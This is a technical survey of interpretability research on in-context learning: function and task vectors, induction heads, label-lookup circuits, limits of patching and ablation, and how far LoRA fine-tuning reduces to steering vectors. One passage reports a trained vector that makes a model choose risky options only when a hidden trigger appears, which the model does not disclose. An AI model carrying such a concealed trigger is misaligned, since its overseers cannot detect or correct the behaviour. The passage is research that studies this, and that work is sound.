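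effect = P(right answer | broken prompt, head output set to ā) − P(right answer | broken prompt)

v = Σ ā, summed over the selected heads

The ranking averages over tasks, so every task uses the same heads, and only their average outputs differ from task to task. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads. They added the sum of these heads' average outputs to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses. It covers only the queries the model had answered correctly with ten proper examples.

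| Model | Examples with shuffled answers | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the average residual stream added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The vector worked better with shuffled examples than with none, probably because shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer wanted. It also worked in ordinary sentences. Without the vector, GPT-J never continued "When I think of x, I usually" with the antonym of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 61.1% of the time.

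Later layers must find the antonym, because adding the vector v can't by itself turn each word into its opposite. If adding v turned the representation of "hot" into that of "cold", and adding it a second time gave "hot" again, 2v would be zero. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that the vector had little effect when they added it in the late layers.

### Task vectors from the residual stream

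In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used the whole residual stream at one position instead of selecting heads. They ran the model on a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer. Plum is a dummy query, which keeps the vector from depending on the word they want to test. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the residual stream at the arrow with the recorded vector.

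Across 18 tasks and seven models, using the task vector in place of examples kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of the full prompt. Without the vector, the models reached 10 to 20% of that accuracy. Results on some tasks were much worse than the average. When GPT-J had to convert capital letters to lowercase, its accuracy was 100% with examples and 46% with the task vector.

The good average that Hendel and colleagues report seems to conflict with the finding of Todd and colleagues, who got only 9.5% from the average residual stream on prompts without examples. The difference may be that Todd and colleagues added their vector to the existing activation, while Hendel and colleagues replaced the activation and chose the layer that gave the best accuracy.

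Hendel and colleagues also tested prompts whose examples conflicted with the vector. In one test, the examples turned verbs into the past tense, but the activation at the arrow was replaced with a vector for the "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two similar tests, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers could still attend to the examples, so these results suggest that on simple tasks those layers make little further use of the examples once the vector is in place. All the answers were single tokens, and Hendel and colleagues expected that harder tasks might need more than one vector.

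### Function-vector heads against induction heads

An older explanation of in-context learning relies on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more probable after the next "Harry". Copying explains how a model repeats patterns, but it's less clear how copying would produce the antonym of a word that isn't among the examples.

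In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They measured induction by how much attention a head gave to the token it should copy, using sequences of 50 random tokens repeated once. For function vectors, they used the patching score of Todd and colleagues. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The two scores were still related, as function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads.

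This correlation can make ablation results misleading. In Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy on ten-example prompts more than removing random heads did, and function-vector heads mattered more. They then removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, accuracy fell only about as much as it did when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

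The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because they are selected for their effect on few-shot answers, while induction heads are selected for their attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on 19 others.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" attributes its disagreement with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure. Earlier researchers often measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did. Induction heads may therefore help a model use a long text but not be the heads it needs to follow ten examples.

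In training checkpoints from seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, so induction may matter more early in training than in a finished model. Suppressing induction heads during training would directly test whether function-vector heads need them to form.

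Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found a change at a similar point in training. They replaced the output of every head with a prediction from its average attention between pairs of tokens over a large body of text. Early in the training of three Pythia models, this did not affect the loss on real text, but it began to around when induction appeared. They could also find function-vector heads in a single forward pass by measuring how far each head departs from its average. The resulting vectors worked about as well as those from heads found by patching.

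### What a function vector contains

A prompt with ten examples gives one function vector, which raises the question of how the examples combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked attention so that the last token could attend only to the query and one example, and recorded the function vector that resulted. They repeated this for each example and fitted the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

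v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights depended on an example's position and were the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real vector was at least 0.925. Adding the weighted sum to prompts without examples gave most of the accuracy that the real vector gave.

The vector is close to a sum across the examples, but some examples count more than others. The example "B → B" fits both capitalising a letter and copying it, while "b → B" fits only capitalising. When Wang and colleagues mixed two ambiguous examples with every clear one, the function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones. They did so even when the examples could not attend to one another, and the preference was stronger when they could. The researchers then let information from other examples affect either where the heads attended or what they copied.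 The vector improved most consistently when this information affected where they attended. How much each example counts therefore depends partly on how it compares with the others.

Function vectors seem to depend partly on how a question is asked. Todd and colleagues had some evidence that the vectors represent the task itself, since without examples they still reached 40.0% on 20 other templates, compared with 57.5% on the original, but those templates changed only the prefixes and separators. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tried larger changes in four Llama and Qwen models. They found that the function vectors for a concept from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those for the same concept from multiple-choice questions.

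They also looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way in every format. They compared each head's outputs on pairs of prompts to see whether prompts about the same concept gave similar outputs. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. In every model, the top ten concept heads and the top ten task heads had at most one head in common.

To compare the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B three antonym pairs, two translations into French and the query "salty". Without steering, the model gave the start of the French word for salty a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. They then added an antonym vector taken from one of three kinds of prompt. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose the most, in percentage points.

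| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" and "dou", which begin French words for sweet, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

A function vector therefore carries information about the form of the answer as well as the task. In multiple-choice prompts the answer begins with a bracket, so the vector makes a bracket more probable. The concept vectors were more consistent but usually had weaker effects, and almost no effect on prompts without examples. Patching between formats again selected the function-vector heads. In-context learning does not seem to mainly use the model's most abstract representation of a task.

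### Tasks that one vector does not capture

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In linear attention, one example can produce only a rank-one map from inputs to answers, so all the outputs lie on one line. Such a map can't swap two vectors x and y unless y is x or −x. Dong and colleagues therefore predicted that task vectors would fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase to lowercase.

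With ten examples, Llama-7B did this perfectly. With the task vector, its accuracy was 91% and 99% on the separate directions but 55% on the mixture, where it usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. Results were similar for verbs and their "-ing" forms, with 80% accuracy on the mixture using examples and 41% using the vector. The full prompt also did poorly on some mixtures. For English and French words it reached only 54%, compared with 35% for the vector.

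Antonyms are an exception, with the vector getting 73% right and the prompt 83%. Dong and colleagues explain this as the case y = −x, but that would require the model to represent opposites as negatives of each other. A simpler explanation is that the model uses one procedure to find an antonym, whichever word of the pair it is given, but two procedures to translate in both directions. The experiment shows that a single task vector fails on many two-way tasks. It is weaker evidence for the rank-one explanation, because the later layers of a language model are not linear.

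Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, replace the fixed vector with something that depends on the input. Let u be a head's output when the prompt has examples, and u′ its output when it can attend only to the rest of the prompt. Let w be the share of attention that does not go to the examples, and b what the head copies from them. Then

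u = w·u′ + b

Suppose u′ is (4, 0), and the examples receive three quarters of the attention and contribute (0, 3). Then w is 0.25 and u is (1, 3).

This only splits a weighted average, so, like the rank-one theorem, it holds for any prompt and any weights. It becomes an empirical claim when one uses the same w and b for new inputs. For each head, Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over a set of prompts, with separate averages for the words of the fixed prompt text, the query and the answer. They call the result a task operator. To use it, they run the model without examples, multiply each head's output by w and add b. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on five tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

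| Method | Translation | Capital letters | Reversing a sequence | Removing duplicates | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58.8% |
| Task vector | 49.2% | 94.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 73.7% |
| Function vector | 36.7% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 57.0% | 63.6% |
| Task operator | 67.2% | 100% | 60.2% | 65.6% | 78.6% |
| Eight examples | 68.8% | 100% | 67.2% | 76.6% | 90.8% |

Fixed vectors did well on capital letters but mostly badly on reversing a sequence. The result for removing duplicates is less clear, because the function vector's performance was fairly close to the operator's in this model.

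Much of the operator's advantage comes from acting at more positions. When Xiong and colleagues applied it only to the fixed words of the prompt, Qwen3-4B's accuracy at reversing fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. Using w or b alone gave no correct answers on the five tasks with words, letters and sequences. They take this as evidence that adding a vector is not enough. But a task vector reached 92.2% on capital letters in the same model, so adding a vector can work if it is chosen differently.

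### Looking up made-up labels

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights classify a sentence from up to twelve labelled examples. The labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" for a pleasant experience and "bar" for an unpleasant one, so a model can't know from pretraining what they mean. Gao and Gao measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 2 nats, the right label is about seven times as probable as the wrong one. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, unless another model is named.

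**Storing the examples.** The residual stream at each label token holds both the label's identity and the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class from the sentence to the label token. Later heads match on the class as the key and copy the label's identity as the value.

Gao and Gao separated the two with pairs of prompts. Swapping the labels foo and bar throughout the prompt reverses the correct answer, and changed the margin by −7.18 nats. Copying only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 into the original prompt produced 86% of this change. In the other test, they kept the labels and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, which changed the margin by −2.87 nats. They then patched the eight heads that picked out the matching labels most sharply. Copying these heads' keys changed the margin by −0.55 nats, and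 copying their values changed it by +0.10. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect, so the answer depends on the sentence's class rather than its wording.

**Matching the query.** About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the class of the new sentence with the keys and copy the labels that match. Since attention weights sum to one, a reader with nothing to copy still has to put its attention somewhere, and it goes to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call the attention sink. If N labels include n that match, and the labels that don't match have a score of zero, the share of attention on the matching labels is roughly

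n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + e^S)

where L is the score of a matching label and S the score of the sink. The full formula has one more term, for the other tokens. With four labels, two of them matching, L = 2 and S = 4, the matching labels get 21% of the attention. If S falls to 1, they get 76%.

The model lowers S when it detects that a label has occurred more than once. It gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect the repeats, and other heads pass this information to the final arrow as a single direction in the residual stream. Adding that direction to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score, relative to that of the matching labels, by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in three readers. Adding random directions changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

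This part of the account is incomplete. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer went through the readers' queries, and Gao and Gao have not identified how the rest reached the answer. Removing the heads that detect repeats had the expected effect on the answers only in Qwen.

A gate makes sense because most text has no examples to look up. Gao and Gao trained small transformers on a similar task, and no gate formed in six runs where looking up the label always gave the right answer. They then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned this version of the task, and all four developed a gate.

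**Suppressing the latest label.** The reader heads favour labels near the end of the prompt. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the probability of the most recent label. Removing the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing random heads, but it left the model biased towards the last label.

When the labels are real words, their meanings can counteract the lookup. Gao and Gao asked the model to sort sentences about animals and food with the labels "animal" and "food", and then exchanged the labels. About 2.9 nats of the margin came from the examples and 2.5 from the meanings of the words, so the two almost cancelled out when the labels were exchanged. The examples had more influence in larger models. With exchanged labels, the margin rose from −0.03 nats in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 1.05 in one with 8 billion.

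Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning is retrieval in this setting, and they found no step that resembles gradient descent. But the attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues constructed to perform a step of gradient descent is also a lookup of this kind, which makes the contrast less sharp. When the starting weight is zero, the values that layer adds up are just the answers. Gao and Gao's circuit still shows no sign of repeated steps that correct earlier errors.

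The circuit also suggests why a fixed vector would fail on this task. The readers mostly copy "foo" for a pleasant sentence and "bar" for a complaint. An average over both kinds of query would contain both labels and favour neither, so it could lead the model to answer with one of the two words but could not determine which. A single vector is enough when the model has already learned the mapping, as it has for antonyms or capital cities, and the examples only have to indicate which mapping to use. When the pairing exists only in the prompt, the model has to look it up again for each query. Reversing a sequence fits neither case, because the model may already have learned to do it, but a single vector at the last token of the prompt recovers little of that ability.

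### What patching and ablation can prove

Some patches succeed regardless of what the model has learned. Gao and Gao copied the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer from the prompt with exchanged labels, and this reproduced the change of −7.18 nats exactly. They point out that the same patch would reproduce the change exactly in any transformer, even one with random weights. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so once those keys and values are the same, every other position must compute the same thing. Only the narrower patches, limited to some layers or to values without keys, are evidence about the model.

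A successful patch of that narrower kind shows that an activation can cause a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. Function vectors work on prompts without examples, where the model has no other source of information about the task, so their success doesn't show that the same heads matter when examples are present. Yin and Steinhardt showed this by ablating the heads.

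Ablation has the opposite problem. Removing heads one at a time can make important heads look unimportant, because other heads may make up for the missing one. When Gao and Gao removed single readers from Qwen3-4B, performance never worsened by more than 0.09 nats. Removing twenty readers together worsened it by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads made almost no difference.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing output. To test whether their circuit was enough, Gao and Gao kept only 67 named heads and the late MLPs at the final position and replaced all the other heads there. When they used averages from ordinary text as the replacement, the margin fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79, about the same as with random heads or none. When they used outputs from similar prompts, a set of 79 heads preserved 0.67 of 1.14 nats, and a random set preserved 0.16. This test covers only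 how the model reads the labels, because the earlier positions, where the model stores the examples, ran unchanged.

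## How far fine-tuning amounts to adding a constant vector

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in different directions for different inputs. If it mostly shifts them in the same direction, a constant vector could replace it, and fine-tuning and activation steering would work in much the same way.

### From a weight change to an activation shift

For any single input h, changing one weight matrix by ΔW has exactly the same effect as adding the vector ΔW·h to that matrix's output activations.

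Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, extend this to the gated MLP in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which multiplies the outputs of two matrices:

MLP(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and φ is a nonlinear function. Suppose one shifts the input by a small Δh. If we ignore products of small changes, the product rule gives this change in the output:

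W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

If one changes the three matrices a little instead, the output changes by

W_d [φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

The brackets have the same form, with ΔW_g h in place of W_g Δh and ΔW_u h in place of W_u Δh. The last term has no counterpart in the first expression, but a vector added after the MLP can supply it.

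In a numerical example where each matrix is a single number, with W_g = 1, W_u = 2, W_d = 1 and φ(x) = x, the input h = 1 gives the output 1 × 2 = 2. Raising W_g and W_u by 0.1 each gives 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31, while the formula gives 2.3. Shifting the input by 0.075 with the old weights also gives 2.31. For h = 2, matching the same weight change takes a shift of 0.15. The required shift therefore depends on the input, and a constant vector can replace the weight change only if that shift varies little across the inputs that matter.

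The formula also gets less accurate as the changes grow. If W_g and W_u each rise by 1, the output for h = 1 is 2 × 3 = 6, but the formula gives 5. Adding a vector Δh before the MLP has a further problem with matrices of normal size, because a single Δh would have to satisfy both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h, which usually have no common solution.

### Where to add the shift

Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the whole block, where the model has added the MLP's output to the residual stream. In the Llama model they measured, MLP outputs had only 40 to 70% of the magnitude of the block's output. An adapter that reads only the MLP's output can't respond to the rest, which includes the attention output. One that reads the full stream can also make up for changes that fine-tuning would have made to attention.

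Only adapters that depend on their input have this advantage. In most models, adding a constant vector just before the MLP's output joins the stream has the same effect as adding it just after. The main adapter of Adila and colleagues depends on its input, because it multiplies h by two thin matrices and adds the result to h. On six benchmarks, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. When they trained one constant vector per layer instead, the average was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model.

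Even when an adapter after the block depends on the input, it and a weight change can each do things the other can't. Take a layer that outputs x + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and suppose the task is to output the absolute value of x. Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight gives x + α·ReLU(x), which is −1 at x = −1 for every α. Steering with an adapter after the block multiplies the whole sum by some β. Getting 1 at x = −1 requires β = −1, but then x = 1 gives −2. Using both, with α = −2 and β = −1, gives the right answer for every x. In practice, training both together helped on some benchmarks and not on others.

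The first-order formula also gives a way to turn a finished LoRA into a vector. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, multiply the LoRA by a strength s and measure how fast the residual stream h changes as s rises from zero. They average this rate over M prompts:

v = (1/M) Σ ∂h(x_m, s)/∂s, at s = 0

The result is exact only if the rate stays the same up to full strength and from prompt to prompt. Kunda and colleagues proved bounds on the errors that arise when either condition fails, and tested the vectors on three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language). The vectors, added at one layer, produced the requested styles 42.6% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best other steering method. A variant that adds correction terms when combining LoRAs reached 46.4%. The LoRAs themselves, active in all layers, reached 78.2%. Part of that gap must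 come from the difference in the number of layers, so the gap doesn't isolate the error due to the approximation.

### LoRA as a steering vector

A constant vector should do best when the training data teach a single general idea. In *out-of-context reasoning*, a fine-tuned model uses a conclusion that its training data only imply. For example, Wang, Engels and colleagues (*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then asked it which city that was. In another task, they trained the model to choose the riskier of two options without saying which was riskier, then asked it to describe its own attitude to risk.

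Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA on one MLP matrix in a single layer, which on these tasks did at least as well as a LoRA in every layer. They then recorded the vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the LoRA had learned a single direction. But cosine doesn't depend on length, and they disregarded its sign, so the LoRA could still have added vectors of different lengths or opposite signs at different tokens.

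To test whether the amount mattered, the researchers averaged the recorded vectors and added the average to the original model as a constant. In a similar task about unnamed mathematical functions, this worked in the early layers, though it was less reliable than the LoRA and generalised worse. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as the LoRA or better. In the city and function tasks, the researchers added these vectors only at the codename, so some of the dependence on the input came from their choice of position.

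Training with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. They also had low cosine similarity to the obvious candidate, which for London would be the activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". Evidently, vectors that point in different directions can have much the same effect on behaviour.

A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one, always added at the last token, to make the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It worked almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. The vector probably changes the attention heads' queries at the last token so that they have a match in the prompt only when the trigger is there. Restoring the original queries stopped the trigger from working. Neither the vector nor the LoRA got the model to report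 that the trigger existed.

### Vectors trained to solve mathematics problems

Solving a mathematics problem takes many steps that vary between problems, so it looks like a harder case for a constant vector. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. The table gives accuracy after training on school problems from GSM8K and testing on other problems from the same set.

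| Model | Before training | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The vectors gave most of the improvement. In the first three models they were 5 to 7 points behind full fine-tuning, and LoRA closed more than half of that gap. Sinii and colleagues say that LoRA always closes it, but their results don't quite support that. On the harder MATH problems, though, Qwen2.5-1.5B did better with vectors (51.4%) than with full fine-tuning (44.5%).

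Sinii and colleagues see this as evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens skills the model already has. They acknowledge that their argument depends on assuming that a vector can only amplify existing features. The reward required the model to put its answer in a box, so some of the rise from about 1% may come from learning that format.

### Splitting an update into shared and input-specific parts

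The broadest test comes from Gröger and colleagues, who adapted 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. Their 26 benchmarks include 17 tasks with labelled answers, such as common-sense questions, news topics and medical exams. The other nine are behaviours:

- Four traits, which are answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points.
- Three transformations, such as repeating the input or returning its last word.
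- Two maps, which follow arbitrary rules. One is a cipher for the first letter of the input, and the other is a table that assigns a word to each first letter.

A LoRA adds ΔW·z to the output of a matrix whose input is z. If μ is the average of z over many prompts, then

ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

The first term is the shared component, which is the same for every prompt. The second is the input-specific component, which averages to zero across prompts. Suppose a LoRA adds (4, 1) for one prompt and (4, −1) for another. The shared component is (4, 0), and the input-specific components are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The shared component accounts for 16/17, or 94%, of the average squared length of the added vectors.

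Gröger and colleagues applied the same split to the total change in the residual stream after each layer. On the tasks, the shared component accounted for 83% of the squared length, and its average cosine with the change for a single prompt was 0.91. But a LoRA with random weights had a cosine of 0.84. Prompts in the same format probably produce similar activations at the last token, where the researchers measured, and any matrix will add similar vectors to similar inputs. The high cosine is therefore weak evidence about what training does.

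Their interventions are more informative. They either replaced everything the LoRA added with the shared component, or subtracted the shared component and left the rest. The table shows how much of the LoRA's gain over the base model remained after each intervention.

| Benchmarks | Shared component only | Shared component removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
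| Maps | 74% | 26% |

The figures for the tasks add up to far more than 100%, so the two components are partly redundant. The figures also depend on how the shared component is estimated. Gröger and colleagues estimated it at the last token of the prompt and used it at every position. When they estimated and removed separate components for the last token and the earlier ones, 84% of the gain remained. With μ averaged over all prompt positions, the shared component alone kept 70% of the gain and the rest alone kept 93%. On the tasks, then, a constant is enough to produce most of the gain, but most of the gain also remains without it. The evidence that a LoRA depends on its shared component is stronger for the traits, where removing it eliminated two thirds of the gain.

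Tasks with arbitrary rules lose the largest share of their gain when only the LoRA's shared component is kept. The cipher task kept 84% of its gain and the lookup table task kept 64%, so the LoRA stored part of the table in its input-specific component.

Full fine-tuning changed the residual stream in a similar pattern, with a cosine of 0.90, but the researchers could not apply the same interventions to it. As the closest alternative, they trained whole matrices without LoRA's low-rank limit. The shared component made up 95% of the squared length of what these matrices added, but by itself it kept only 69% of the gain on the traits, while LoRA's kept 87% in the same comparison.

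### One trained vector per layer

If a constant vector is enough, one should be able to train it directly. The *shift adapter* of Gröger and colleagues adds one trained vector per layer, after the whole block, at every position. Its accuracy averaged 0.746 over the 17 tasks and 18 models, compared with 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the base models.

The two methods also corrected mostly the same mistakes. Of the questions that the base model got wrong and one method got right, the other method also got 82% right, compared with the 51% expected if the two had corrected questions at random. The vectors were specific to their tasks. They raised accuracy by 12.4 points on the task they were trained for and lowered it by 0.4 points on the other 16, the same drop that random vectors of equal length caused.

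This near-perfect match with LoRA is better than the results of Adila and colleagues and Sinii and colleagues would suggest. Learning rates may be one reason. The best rates for the vectors varied by a factor of 1,000 between models and tasks, and Gröger and colleagues tried eight rates for each combination, while Adila and colleagues tried five. The benchmarks also differ: in most of the 17 tasks the model chooses among given answers, while GSM8K requires it to work through several steps.

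The comparison with full fine-tuning is less convincing. Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718, below even rank-1 LoRA, which suggests that it could have scored higher with more than 500 training steps or different learning rates.

### Trained against extracted vectors

Extracted vectors did much worse than trained ones. Gröger and colleagues extracted vectors in three ways: the mean difference between contrasting examples, the main direction of those differences, and the average change that examples in a prompt produce. They tried each at its best single layer and at every layer. They scored the traits by the gain over the base model, which they call adherence, and the other tasks by the share of exact matches.

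| Behaviours | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Transformations | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Maps | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| All nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

They picked the best extracted variant by its score on the test instructions, which favoured extraction. The scoring of three traits favoured training, because it measured how many words an answer shared with a prompted model's answers, and the trained vectors had been trained on such answers. That scoring can't explain the gap on the transformations and maps, or the result on AxBench, where another language model judges steered answers on 500 concepts. On AxBench, the trained vectors scored 0.867, LoRA 0.914 and the best extracted vector 0.207. The extracted vectors mostly left the answers relevant to the question but failed to bring in the concept.

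Extraction came close to training on only one behaviour, bullet points (0.88 against 0.89). Training may do better on the others because it adjusts the vector according to its effect on the output, and so accounts for everything the later layers do with it.

### Whether examples in a prompt have the same effect

The change that examples in a prompt make to the residual stream can be split in the same way. Gröger and colleagues used four examples and averaged the change at the last token over many queries. This shared component alone kept 64% of the examples' gain on the traits, 46% on the transformations and 42% on four of the tasks. For LoRAs trained in the same runs, the figures were 87%, 89% and 83%. The effect of examples thus seems to depend more on the query than the effect of a LoRA does, as one would expect if attention heads look up the relevant example each time.

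Removing the shared component eliminated the gain on the traits and transformations. This is limited evidence that the component's direction matters there, because subtracting a random vector of the same length left only about 15% of the gain, so a change of that size removes most of it in any direction. The direction did matter on the tasks, where 39% of the gain remained after removing the shared component, compared with 80% after subtracting a random vector.

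The shared component of the examples was also nearly at right angles to LoRA's, with median cosines of at most 0.04 on the traits, transformations and tasks. Gröger and colleagues conclude that in-context learning reaches similar behaviour by another route. However, the two vectors aren't fully comparable, because the LoRA vector for a layer is what the adapter adds at that layer, while the vector for the examples is the total change up to that layer. When the researchers compared total changes, the cosine was still near zero in the first layers, but it reached about 0.5 in the late layers on the traits and transformations and 0.74 on the tasks, so the two methods end with partly similar activations. Wang and colleagues found low cosines even between vectors trained for the same task, so a low cosine alone doesn't show that the mechanisms differ.

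### Whether the base model already holds the ability

Gröger and colleagues conclude that, in general, the base model already has the expertise for a task and adaptation only brings it out. They call this the potentiality principle. They argue that when adding a constant vector is enough, the frozen model must compute every difference between one answer and another, since the vector is the same for every input.

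The success of a constant vector doesn't prove that the model already knew the content. Vectors trained directly on a random lookup table learned it about as well as LoRA, although the model couldn't have learned the entries in pretraining. One set of vectors could hold about 200 entries, and the number of correct answers fell when the table was larger. A rank-1 LoRA held 95% of a 500-entry table. A single vector can't store a list in the layer where it is added, but vectors at every layer apparently can, in a form that the frozen layers can read.

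Gröger and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the vectors generalise. With vectors trained on 8 of the 26 letters in the lookup table, the model correctly answered 28% of prompts with those letters and 0.1% of prompts with the others, which is memorisation. On the traits, vectors trained on eight examples produced 59% of the gain from vectors trained on 80, measured on new instructions. Eight answers can't teach a model French, so the vectors must have drawn on an ability the model already had. As a general criterion, though, this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it counts any behaviour that generalises from a constant vector as one the model already had.

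A more independent test uses the base model before any adaptation. The researchers trained a linear classifier on its activations to predict the answers to six simple rules, such as the number of words in a list modulo three. Across four models, the vectors learned only rules whose answers the classifier could already recover. It could not recover the number of vowels modulo three, and on that rule the vectors stayed near the chance level of 33%, but a rank-64 LoRA reached 55% in Llama 3.2 3B and 52% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. So adaptation can add something that the base model doesn't represent in an easily readable form, and the word "only" in the principle is too strong. The principle still holds up well for most of the ordinary tasks and behaviours in the study.

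The difference between LoRA and a constant vector is much larger early in pretraining. Gröger and colleagues adapted checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B to answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai and Kannada, using 160 example answers for each. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA produced 40 to 42 of the scripts, the trained vectors produced 7 or 8, and LoRA's shared component alone produced none. After 105 billion tokens, the trained vectors produced 38 to 41, and LoRA's shared component alone produced 37 to 40.

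They infer that the model acquired the ability between the two checkpoints and that LoRA had supplied it before then. But the earlier checkpoint may already have contained some information about these scripts that LoRA could use and a constant vector could not. Only 160 answers is very little to learn a writing system from, even to pass a test that checked the script and screened out repetitive text but did not check whether the answers made sense.

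## Applying examples and steering at the same time

Most of the studies so far apply one method at a time and then compare the results. If examples and a steering vector act on the same thing inside the model, some amount of steering should be able to replace some number of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by varying both together.

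Most of the questions were about personas. Each is a yes-or-no question about whether the model would say a statement such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". Five sets of 1,000 questions covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning, all of which chat models normally disown. The persona's answer is yes to half the statements and no to the rest, so a model can't match it by always agreeing.

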